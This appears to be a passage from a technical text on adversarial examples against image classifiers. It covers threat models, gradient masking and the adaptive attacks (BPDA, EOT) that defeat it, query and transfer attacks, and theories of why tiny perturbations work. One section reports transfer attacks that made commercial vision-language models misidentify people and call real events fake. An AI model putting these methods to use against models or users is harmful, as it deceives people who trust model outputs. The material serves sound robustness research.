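| Translucent-box | The architecture, training method, kind of training data and defence, but not the weights | Train similar networks and attack those |
| Black-box | Only the outputs for inputs that the adversary sends | Send many altered inputs and compare the outputs |

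Other researchers often call translucent-box adversaries black-box too, since neither kind knows the weights. A white-box adversary may know less about the training data than a translucent-box one, but this doesn't make perturbations harder to find, because the network's label depends only on the weights and the input.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. Modern ciphers follow it, so their algorithms are public and only the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to neural networks and don't allow a defence to rely on a secret algorithm, even in a black-box test.

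They do allow small secrets that meet two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. New random numbers for each image meet both conditions. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an adversary can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

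By this standard, a network's weights are a poor secret. Replacing them means retraining the network, and some perturbations computed for the old network, unlike an old cryptographic key, will probably still work after the change. An adversary who can query the network can also train an approximate copy without seeing the weights.

### A bound on every other adversary

The minimal distance Δ(x) depends on the network and the image, not on what the adversary knows about them. Any perturbation a black-box adversary uses to change the label therefore has length at least Δ(x). A white-box adversary could find the same perturbation by ignoring the weights, so an optimal adversary never needs a larger change when it knows more.

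In the toy network with four pixels, an adversary can compute the smallest ℓ2 perturbation directly from the weights, and it has length 0.5. Without the weights, the adversary might guess that brightening the first two pixels and darkening the last two, all by the same amount, would work. This also fools the network, but only at a length of 0.71, because half of the pixels have no effect on the gap between the logits.

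Robust accuracy against the best possible white-box adversary is therefore a guaranteed minimum against any other adversary with the same budget. A network that resists people who lack its weights may still fail as soon as someone obtains them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the white-box setting became the most common one because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurements.

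This assumption is useful even if nobody intends to attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An adversary who searches for failures has a much better chance. One of the MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested made no errors on its training images, even after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so random testing would have made it look very stable. But perturbations computed from its weights, with an average size of only 0.058, fooled it on every image.

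Assuming full knowledge also makes claims about a defence easier to refute. A defence's inventors might claim that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 1.5 changes the label, whatever the adversary knows. A single perturbation below that length that changes the label disproves the claim. If they made the claim only for adversaries with limited knowledge, they could answer a successful attack by saying that the attacker knew too much. Attackers must also stay within the stated limit. A perturbation that is small under ℓ∞ but has an ℓ2 length of 2 may be worth reporting, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

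### When the gradients mislead

The bound holds for the best possible white-box adversary, but a particular gradient attack can be much weaker. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the toy network. A tiny change to a pixel then has no effect on the logits, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the perturbation (0.36, 0, −0.48, 0) still fools the network. The defence rounds the first pixel to 0.6 and the third to 0.4, and "turtle" scores higher, 2.3 to 1.6.

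This is gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless but the adversarial examples remain. An adversary who can only send queries might do better than PGD here. Brightening the first pixel by a full tenth raises the score for "turtle" by 0.3, which shows the adversary which way to change the pixel. A white-box adversary who reads the defence's code can do better still by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding.

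An attack designed around a particular defence is called adaptive. Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks are of very little use, because existing attacks and their settings were developed against older defences.

#### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early defence that seemed to work well. The defender first trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature. The probabilities from this network then serve as labels for training a second network of the same design at the same temperature. After training, the defender sets T back to 1 and uses the second network. Its inventors reported that the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

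Carlini and Wagner showed why those attacks failed. Because the logits are divided by T during training, the second network learns logits about T times as large as usual to produce confident answers. With T = 100, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. When T returns to 1, the gaps between the logits are so large that the gradient rounds to zero, and both DeepFool and the penalty method of 2013 stop working. Croce and Hein later found the same problem with PGD.

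The Carlini–Wagner attacks use the logits directly, and they succeeded on every image. The penalty method needed only a small fix, dividing the logits by the temperature T before computing the loss. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 did not change the average distance to the adversarial examples.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost nothing, which is slightly too harsh given their own figures. With distillation, the average ℓ2 perturbation for randomly chosen targets grew from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase isn't trivial, but it is a very different result from stopping all but one attack in 200.

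#### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues then examined defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, under the threat model stated for each defence.

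They found three kinds of masking and an attack for each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attack runs the defence normally, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step's output is close to its input, the attack can simply ignore the step. This technique is called BPDA, for backward pass differentiable approximation.
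- Others change the image or the network at random, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT.
- A third group passes the image through a long series of computations, in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attack searches over a different variable, chosen to avoid these computations.

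Of the seven defences that relied on masked gradients, four ended with an accuracy of 0%, one with 5%, one with 9% and one with 55%. The other two defences both used a form of adversarial training, and they kept accuracies of 47% and 15%. The 15% was for a perturbation budget only half as large, so avoiding masked gradients doesn't guarantee a strong defence.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking:

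- A single step fools the network more often than many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

An optimal white-box adversary would never produce these results, so they show that the attack is weak, not that the network is strong. In Croce and Hein's tests, for example, the random Square Attack succeeded on a network where the gradient-based FAB had failed.

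#### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Schwinn and colleagues report that later tests found flaws in most of the past decade's unproven defences, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still lists masked gradients among the main causes of overestimated robustness, along with badly configured attacks and too narrow a range of tests.

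One of the warning signs appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting. With ε = 255/255, an attack can replace the whole image, so accuracy should drop to zero. None of the iterative attacks that used cross-entropy reduced a ResNet-20 network's accuracy to zero, and one left it at 16% on one dataset. In response, the study worked on a better loss for Auto-PGD.

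Some defences pass the adaptive tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) evaluates defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. One of them, Hyperprior, masked its gradients and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Two others, which aim for more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. On these two, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, which suggests that the gradients were meaningful. At ε = 16/255, however, a version of BPDA sometimes did better than PGD with the true gradients, so these defences may mask their gradients somewhat at large ε.

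### Attacking without the weights

A black-box adversary's main options are to estimate the gradient by querying the target network, or to attack a different network and hope that the perturbation transfers.

#### Queries

An adversary who can see the toy network's logits can reconstruct the gradient with five queries. One query is the original image, and each of the other four brightens one pixel by 0.01. Brightening the first pixel shrinks the gap between the logits by 0.03, so the gradient's first entry is −3. The other three entries are 0, 4 and 0.

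For a photograph of 268,203 numbers, this method would need more than 268,000 queries for a single gradient, and PGD needs tens or hundreds of gradients. Practical attacks change many pixels at once, or search at random as Square Attack does. The task is even harder if the network returns only a label, because a small change doesn't affect the label when the image is away from the decision boundary. The adversary first has to reach the boundary and then try small steps from there.

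A defender can make queries less useful. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that systematically distorts the information an attacker gets from the outputs, so that the attack follows a wrong direction. It kept working against two adaptive attacks, including one that averages over many queries, because averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias. But the defence addresses adversaries who depend on the outputs, and someone with the underlying network's weights could compute the true gradient directly.

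#### Substitute models and transfer

An adversary can also use queries to collect labelled images, train a substitute network on them, and use the substitute's gradients to find perturbations that fool it. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) tested this on a 16-layer network for CIFAR-100, with an 8-layer substitute. More than 80% of the perturbations changed the original network's label, but only 56% produced the label the adversary had chosen.

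Collecting the labels can expose the adversary. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, one round of this attack took 4,480 queries, and many of the images were unlike normal ones. Given large enough batches of queries, a detector could very reliably distinguish the adversary's queries from ordinary use before the substitute was good enough for a strong attack.

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that perturbations can transfer from one network to another without any queries to the second. They trained two MNIST networks, one with 100 units per hidden layer and the other with 200. Perturbations computed for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time, and those computed for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. These rates are low, but neither network made any errors on the original images or on images with larger random noise.

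In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations by 60% to 70% without changing their direction. Networks A and B had different layer sizes but trained on the same half of MNIST. Network C had the same design as A but trained on the other half. The table shows how often perturbations computed for one network fooled another.

| Computed for | Tested on | Estimated minimum (about 0.06) | Enlarged to 0.1 |
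|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |

Each network misclassified about 2% of the original images, and random noise of size 0.1 raised this only to between 2.6% and 2.8%. The directions of the perturbations clearly affect all three networks' error rates, but the smallest perturbation that fools one network is usually too small to fool another.

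A second toy network shows why. Its logit for "whale" is again four times the third pixel, but its logit for "turtle" is twice the first pixel plus the second pixel plus 0.2. For the original image, both networks give 3.6 for "whale" and 1.1 for "turtle". The smallest perturbation for the first network, (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), makes the two logits equal in that network. In the second network, "whale" still has the higher logit, 2.0 to 1.7. If the adversary lengthens the perturbation from 0.5 to 0.6, "turtle" has the higher logit in both networks.

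For a linear network, the length needed in a given direction is

d / cos θ

where d is the distance to that network's boundary and θ is the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path to the boundary. For the second toy network, d is 0.546 and cos θ is 0.96, so the perturbation has to be at least 0.57 long. A minimal perturbation has no length to spare for a different boundary or a slightly wrong direction.

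Carlini and Wagner tested how well adversarial examples transfer between networks by changing their attack so that it continued until the target class led by a chosen margin κ in the logits. Between two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20. For a network with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% at κ = 40, so an adversary could have defeated distillation without using the distilled network's gradients.

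Attacking several substitutes at once also helps. Ge and colleagues search for a perturbation that fools many substitutes, test it on other networks not used in the search, and use it against the real target only if it fools enough of those. This raised transfer rates considerably, so a test with one substitute can make a defence look better than it is.

#### Transfer to commercial models

Transfer also works against large commercial models that answer questions about pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on several public CLIP models, which convert pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. They used PGD to make the altered picture's numbers as similar as possible to those of a target picture, with ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. They had no access to the commercial models' weights and didn't query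 them to guide the search.

In one experiment, they took photographs of ten celebrities and altered each one to resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 altered images. They then asked four models to name the person:

| Model | Named the chosen wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
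| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

Llama's weights are public, but the attack didn't use them. The last column counts any answer that didn't name the right person as a success, which is a lenient standard. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the table because they refuse to identify people, but other perturbations did affect them. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of famous historical events to match the text "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real. GPT 5.4 called the events fake in 67.5% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%.

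Comparison with a white-box attack shows roughly how much harder an attack is without the weights, though the networks and tasks are very different. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier give every photograph a randomly chosen label, using ℓ∞ changes that averaged 0.006, or about 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps. Without the weights, Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of eight steps and produced the chosen name in about a fifth to a half of cases. They deliberately used an old, simple attack, and they point out that a determined attacker could try many versions of a picture in private and publish only one that works.

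### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Critics have long argued that the adversaries in this research are unrealistic. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complain that most papers on defences study "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. The paper is more concerned with which changes the adversary may make than with what the adversary knows. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the video. The viewers know the stream is illegal and don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen, so the streamer has no reason to keep the changes small.

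Gilmer and colleagues also question the usual assumption that the defender commits to a network first and the adversary then studies it. If the adversary has to commit first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. In practice the two sides often take turns, which is easier for the defender than resisting every future attack with one fixed network.

Miller and colleagues object to the assumption of full knowledge. They accept that an adversary may know the classifier or be able to build a good substitute. But many systems might also have a detector that looks for suspicious images. They argue that only an insider would know how the detector works, and that a company should deal with insiders by other means, such as restricting access to sensitive information. They therefore propose testing against an adversary who knows the classifier but not the detector. A system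 can help keep the detector secret by never revealing that it has rejected an image.

In tests of a detector protecting a CIFAR-10 network, at most about 13% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations both changed the label and escaped detection when the adversary didn't know about the detector, compared with about 25% when the adversary did. The detector was still useful, but a test without full knowledge would have missed about half of the successful attacks. A better adaptive attack might succeed more than 25% of the time.

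In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its deep-learning detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small number of the remaining pages and found tricks that had been known for decades.

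The phishing evidence is weaker than it seems, because the sample included only pages on which the detector was uncertain. As Biggio and Roli point out, a capable attacker would try to make the classifier confidently wrong, and such a page would not be in the sample. A successful attack might also never reach a public database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

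The effort an attack takes is a stronger argument against assuming that the adversary knows the whole network. A spammer on Facebook has to get past several layers of defence, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to block people who send many queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Criminals who can succeed this way have little reason to compute gradients.

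A survey and a paper on network intrusion detection support parts of the objection. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They conclude that all six main types of attack in the literature, including white-box evasion, are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have too much access and can send too many queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, since outsiders can neither see the weights nor send test queries. An intruder also can't change the measured properties of network traffic independently, as an attacker can with pixels.

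There are good replies to the part of the objection about the adversary's knowledge. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can mount a white-box attack on it. Even if the weights are secret, Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can compute gradients on public models instead. They agree that adversarial examples have had little practical effect so far and that cruder tricks often work just as well. But they argue that invisibility matters when a user looks at a picture and trusts a model's description of it, because an obvious alteration would warn the user.

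The white-box assumption is also useful for measuring networks, even if no real attacker ever computes a gradient. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2019), Gilmer and colleagues themselves say that errors found by optimisation "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. They would like researchers to present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect the test to fit the purpose. A test of whether spammers can get past a filter they have no access to should use only what those spammers can do, but finding out how small a change can make a self-driving car's vision system fail requires the network's weights.

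## Why is such a small change enough?

DeepFool's average perturbation for an ImageNet photograph was between 1/370 and 1/530 the length of the photograph. When Szegedy and colleagues discovered the problem in 2013, they guessed that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, so rare that a random test almost never hits one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, based on how linear functions behave when they have many inputs.

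### Many tiny changes that add up

Against a linear classifier, the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit of ε moves every input value by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that each change pushes the score toward the wrong class. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, this shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no value changes by more than ε.

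A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either m or −m, and the adversary changes each value by 1/255, which is one brightness step. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the weighted sum shifts by 150,528 × m/255, or about 590m. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has size about √n, so the shift is only about 1.5m. Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, but the first shifts the sum √150,528, or about 388, times as far.

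Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to fool them. ReLUs and similar units are designed to behave linearly over wide ranges because this makes networks easier to train. To test the idea, they changed an image of a handwritten digit by varying amounts, ε, in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and plotted the ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight lines that bent at a few points, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. The adversarial examples therefore filled broad regions, which contradicts the earlier suggestion that they are scattered among ordinary inputs like the rational numbers among the reals.

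An RBF network is a much less linear classifier, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. With ε = 0.25, it still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. A deep network with nearly linear units misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Cancellation also explains why training on noisy images gives so little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the deep network on digits with a random ±ε added to each pixel, its error rate under attack fell only from 89.4% to 86.2%.

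### How much larger does random noise have to be?

In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of only about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

In a 784-pixel image, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 28, and the adversarial perturbations have a length of about 1.7. But the noise spreads over 784 perpendicular directions, so it typically moves the image by only about 1 in any one of them. That is often too little to cross a boundary 1.7 away in a particular direction.

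Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived a general rule. If the boundary is flat, the length needed in a given direction is again Δ(x) / cos θ, as for transfer between linear networks. For a random direction in n dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/√n in size, so the length is about √n times Δ(x). They also considered an adversary who can use only k randomly chosen directions but can combine them freely. The smallest perturbation available to this adversary has a length of about

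√(n/k) · Δ(x)

A perturbation confined to a random k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space is random noise when k = 1 and the ordinary adversarial perturbation when k = n. An adversary restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum size, which may still be hard to see. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions. It changed a network's label to "pineapple", though the altered picture looked the same as the original.

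#### The curvature condition

For a curved boundary, the rule holds if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. Their condition is

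κ · (distance to the boundary) ≤ 0.2k / (ζn)

for every wrong class whose boundary is close enough to matter. The factor ζ depends on k and on the required certainty, and it is close to 1 when k is in the hundreds. If the condition holds, the smallest perturbation in the k directions is very likely to have between 0.875 and 1.45 times the predicted length, apart from two further factors that are also close to 1 for large k.

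The condition is strict. When k is a thousandth of n, the radius of the balls must be at least 5,000 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in a 224-by-224 image, it must be more than 750,000 times that distance. But the rule may still work when the condition fails. It was accurate in tests on four networks with 1,000 images each, where the measured lengths averaged 1.04 to 1.10 times the prediction when k was a hundredth of n. That was the smallest k tested, and it still means about 1,500 directions for an ImageNet photograph, so the measurements support the rule better for partly random perturbations than for pure noise.

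*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017), a later review, reports that the boundaries are nearly flat in most directions but sharply curved in a few. A random direction will mostly miss the curved ones, which may be why the rule works so well.

### Where the linear explanation falls short

A network's score can be nonlinear even where its boundary is flat, as the 2017 review points out. For example, cubing a linear score makes it very nonlinear but leaves the boundary where it was. DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet-18 are stronger evidence against linearity. They were nearly parallel to the boundary where they reached it, but would have met it at a right angle if the score had been linear around the image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that linearity doesn't easily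 explain why attacks with many steps work so much better than attacks with one. Networks seem linear enough for a single step to succeed often, but not for that step to be the smallest possible.

A more basic problem is that a shift of 590m is large only relative to the gap between the scores, and that gap can also grow with the number of values. Suppose a classifier separates bright images from dark ones by their average value, with the boundary at 0.5. To change the label of an image with an average of 0.75, the adversary has to darken the values by 0.25 on average, whether there are a hundred of them or 150,528. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.25√n, which increases with the number of values, n.

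Fawzi and colleagues' review gives an example of the opposite kind. One class consists of vertical stripes and the other of horizontal stripes, but every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the first class and darker by *a* in the second. A linear classifier can label all the images correctly from this brightness difference alone. Changing each pixel by slightly more than *a* changes the label, again however many pixels the image has.

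High dimension alone therefore doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. In DeepFool's linear approximation, the distance to the boundary is the score gap divided by the length of its gradient, so an explanation has to show why training produces gradients that are so large compared with the gaps. Both the patterns that networks learn from their data and where training puts the boundary may contribute.

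*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) also describes classes of images on which linear classifiers aren't vulnerable. It points out that the perturbations that make a linear classifier confuse 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool GoogLeNet on photographs. The vulnerability of linear classifiers may therefore be a poor guide to that of deep networks.

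### Boundaries that run close to the images

Tanay and Griffin base their explanation on the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. They vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can label them all correctly even if its boundary tilts so far that it lies close to them.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for every whale and −1 for every turtle, and the second varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. A classifier with the score x₁ labels every image correctly, and so does one with the score x₁ + 10x₂, because the extra term is never larger than 0.1. A whale at (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the first classifier's boundary but only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second's. The smallest perturbation that reaches the second boundary is about (−0.01, −0.1). It lies almost entirely along the second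 coordinate, where real images barely vary, so no ordinary test image would reveal the weakness.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. A penalty on large weights during training should reduce it, because a large weight on x₂ does little to separate the classes. Szegedy and colleagues' results for three linear MNIST classifiers fit this prediction:

| Penalty on large weights | Average size of perturbation | Test error |
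|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 20% |

The strongest penalty more than doubled the size of the perturbations but nearly tripled the error rate, so some of the sensitivity was useful, at least for these classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also works by removing the tilt.

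In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) model natural images as lying on a low-dimensional sheet, called a manifold. In their account, the network's decision boundary quickly moves close to the whole sheet early in training. It then slowly develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side. An adversary can therefore cross the boundary by moving an image a short way off the sheet. This would explain both why the perturbations are so small and why they look like noise instead of features of the new class.

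Shamir and colleagues report experiments on synthetic and natural data that support the model. But Salvatore and colleagues note that other researchers have also found adversarial examples on the sheet, so leaving it can't be the whole explanation.

### Does high dimension make adversarial examples inevitable?

Another group of explanations depends on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, only 2% of the surface lies within 0.02 of the plane of the equator. In 10,000 dimensions, about 95% does, whichever direction one chooses as north. Any region that covers half the sphere is therefore very close to almost every point on the sphere.

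Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this to a classifier that has to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a version with radii of 1 and 1.3. A rule that separates the spheres at a distance of 1.15 from the centre classifies every point correctly, and the smallest perturbation that changes its answer has length 0.15.

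*Adversarial Spheres* proves that a classifier's error rate, if nonzero, limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. This distance is greatest when the errors form a single round cap. In 10,000 dimensions, a cap covering a thousandth of the inner sphere is only about 0.031 from a typical point. Shrinking the cap to a millionth of the sphere raises the distance to only about 0.048, so even a very accurate network would have errors close to nearly every input.

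The theorem doesn't apply to a network without errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for this data. Standard training, however, has great difficulty finding one in high dimensions. The theorem also doesn't fully explain the results on MNIST, where *Adversarial Spheres* finds that networks could be more robust without making fewer errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

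#### A theorem for perfect classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate their theorem. Suppose that images are points in a cube with values between 0 and 1, and that the network gives a certain label to less than half of the cube. For a random image of that class, the probability that the network already misclassifies it, or that an ℓ2 perturbation of length at most ε changes its label, is at least

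1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of its images. In an image with 150,528 values, this length corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about two thirds of a brightness step.

Real classes don't fill the cube evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated their volumes by enclosing each class in the tightest box aligned with its main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 64 by 64 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−1.82n), with n = 12,288. U is then at least 10^9700, and the theorem gives no guarantee until the root-mean-square change reaches about three quarters of the full brightness range.

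The boxes are probably too small, because they contain altered copies of only 300 photographs per class. But the exponent would have to fall from 1.82 to about 0.002 for the theorem to explain the perturbations measured at this resolution.

Human vision suggests the same conclusion. The theorem covers any way of assigning labels to images, including a person's, so if natural images met its assumptions, tiny changes should fool people too. People seem to escape this limit. (Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so all that researchers know directly is that the changes that fool networks don't usually fool people.)

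#### What happens at higher resolution

Even if the theorems don't apply, more pixels may make networks easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same kinds of pictures at four resolutions and attacked them all. The table shows the perturbation size needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The figures are converted from mean squared changes.

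| Task | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Which AI made the picture | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images have 39 times as many values. Their perturbations were fainter but had a greater total ℓ2 length, so whether large images are "easier to fool" depends on the measure. These results lie between two cases. If the networks had only averaged out the extra detail, the change per value would have stayed the same and the ℓ2 length would have grown about sixfold. If the ℓ2 length had stayed the same, the change per value would have fallen about sixfold.

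Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the theorem to targeted perturbations. If the target class fills a thousandth of the cube, reaching it adds at most about 1.5 to the perturbation's ℓ2 length, however many pixels there are. The proof relies on the same unrealistic assumption about density, but in their experiments the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen class did shrink as resolution increased. They leave open whether this comes from geometry or from the design of the networks.

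### One change that fools a network on most images

The explanations so far concern the boundary around a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that the boundaries around different images have a lot in common. They looked for one perturbation that would change a network's labels for most photographs:

1. Start with no perturbation and go through a set of training images.
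2. If the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, use DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does.
3. Add this to the perturbation, and project the result back within the size limit.
4. Repeat until the perturbation fools the network on enough of the images.

Perturbations computed from 10,000 training images and limited to 10 brightness steps per value changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each ImageNet class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

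These perturbations are much larger than the smallest one for each image. For CaffeNet, the ℓ2 limit was about 4% of the length of a typical image, or roughly 15 times DeepFool's average. But they are far more effective than noise of the same length:

| Perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, CaffeNet | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 10% |
| Random direction among 100 shared ones | 38% |
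| Universal perturbation | 85% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the 100 shared directions by computing the smallest perturbation for each of many images. Each of these perturbations points straight at the nearby boundary, and a small number of directions accounted for most of them. If the boundaries around different images were unrelated, the perturbations would point in unrelated directions, and the best universal perturbation would do little better than noise. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions fooled the network on new images almost four times as often as ordinary noise.

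This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact starting point. But there is more than one harmful direction, since five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, computed from the same images in different orders, were nearly perpendicular to each other. According to Fawzi and colleagues' 2017 review, later work linked universal perturbations to shared directions in which the boundary curves towards the images, so a shorter step reaches it. The linear explanation does not include this curvature.

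Universal perturbations also tend to produce the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy especially large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from almost any image.

### How much of image space does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues develop this idea into a general explanation. They consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from images of random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, mainly with the participation ratio, which is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest.

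For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the samples from each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of a class varied in about ten. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a slightly lower confidence threshold, the figures were over 130,000 of 150,528 directions and about 20. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class that spreads in so many directions must come close to every image. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to a set with k dimensions is about

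(n − k) / 6

provided that the set extends far enough in each of its dimensions. With n = 3,072, this is about 510 for a set with ten dimensions and only 2 for one with 3,060.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the classes of more robust networks had fewer dimensions and lay farther from random points. Even in the most robust networks, the classes had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250, well above the roughly ten for real images.

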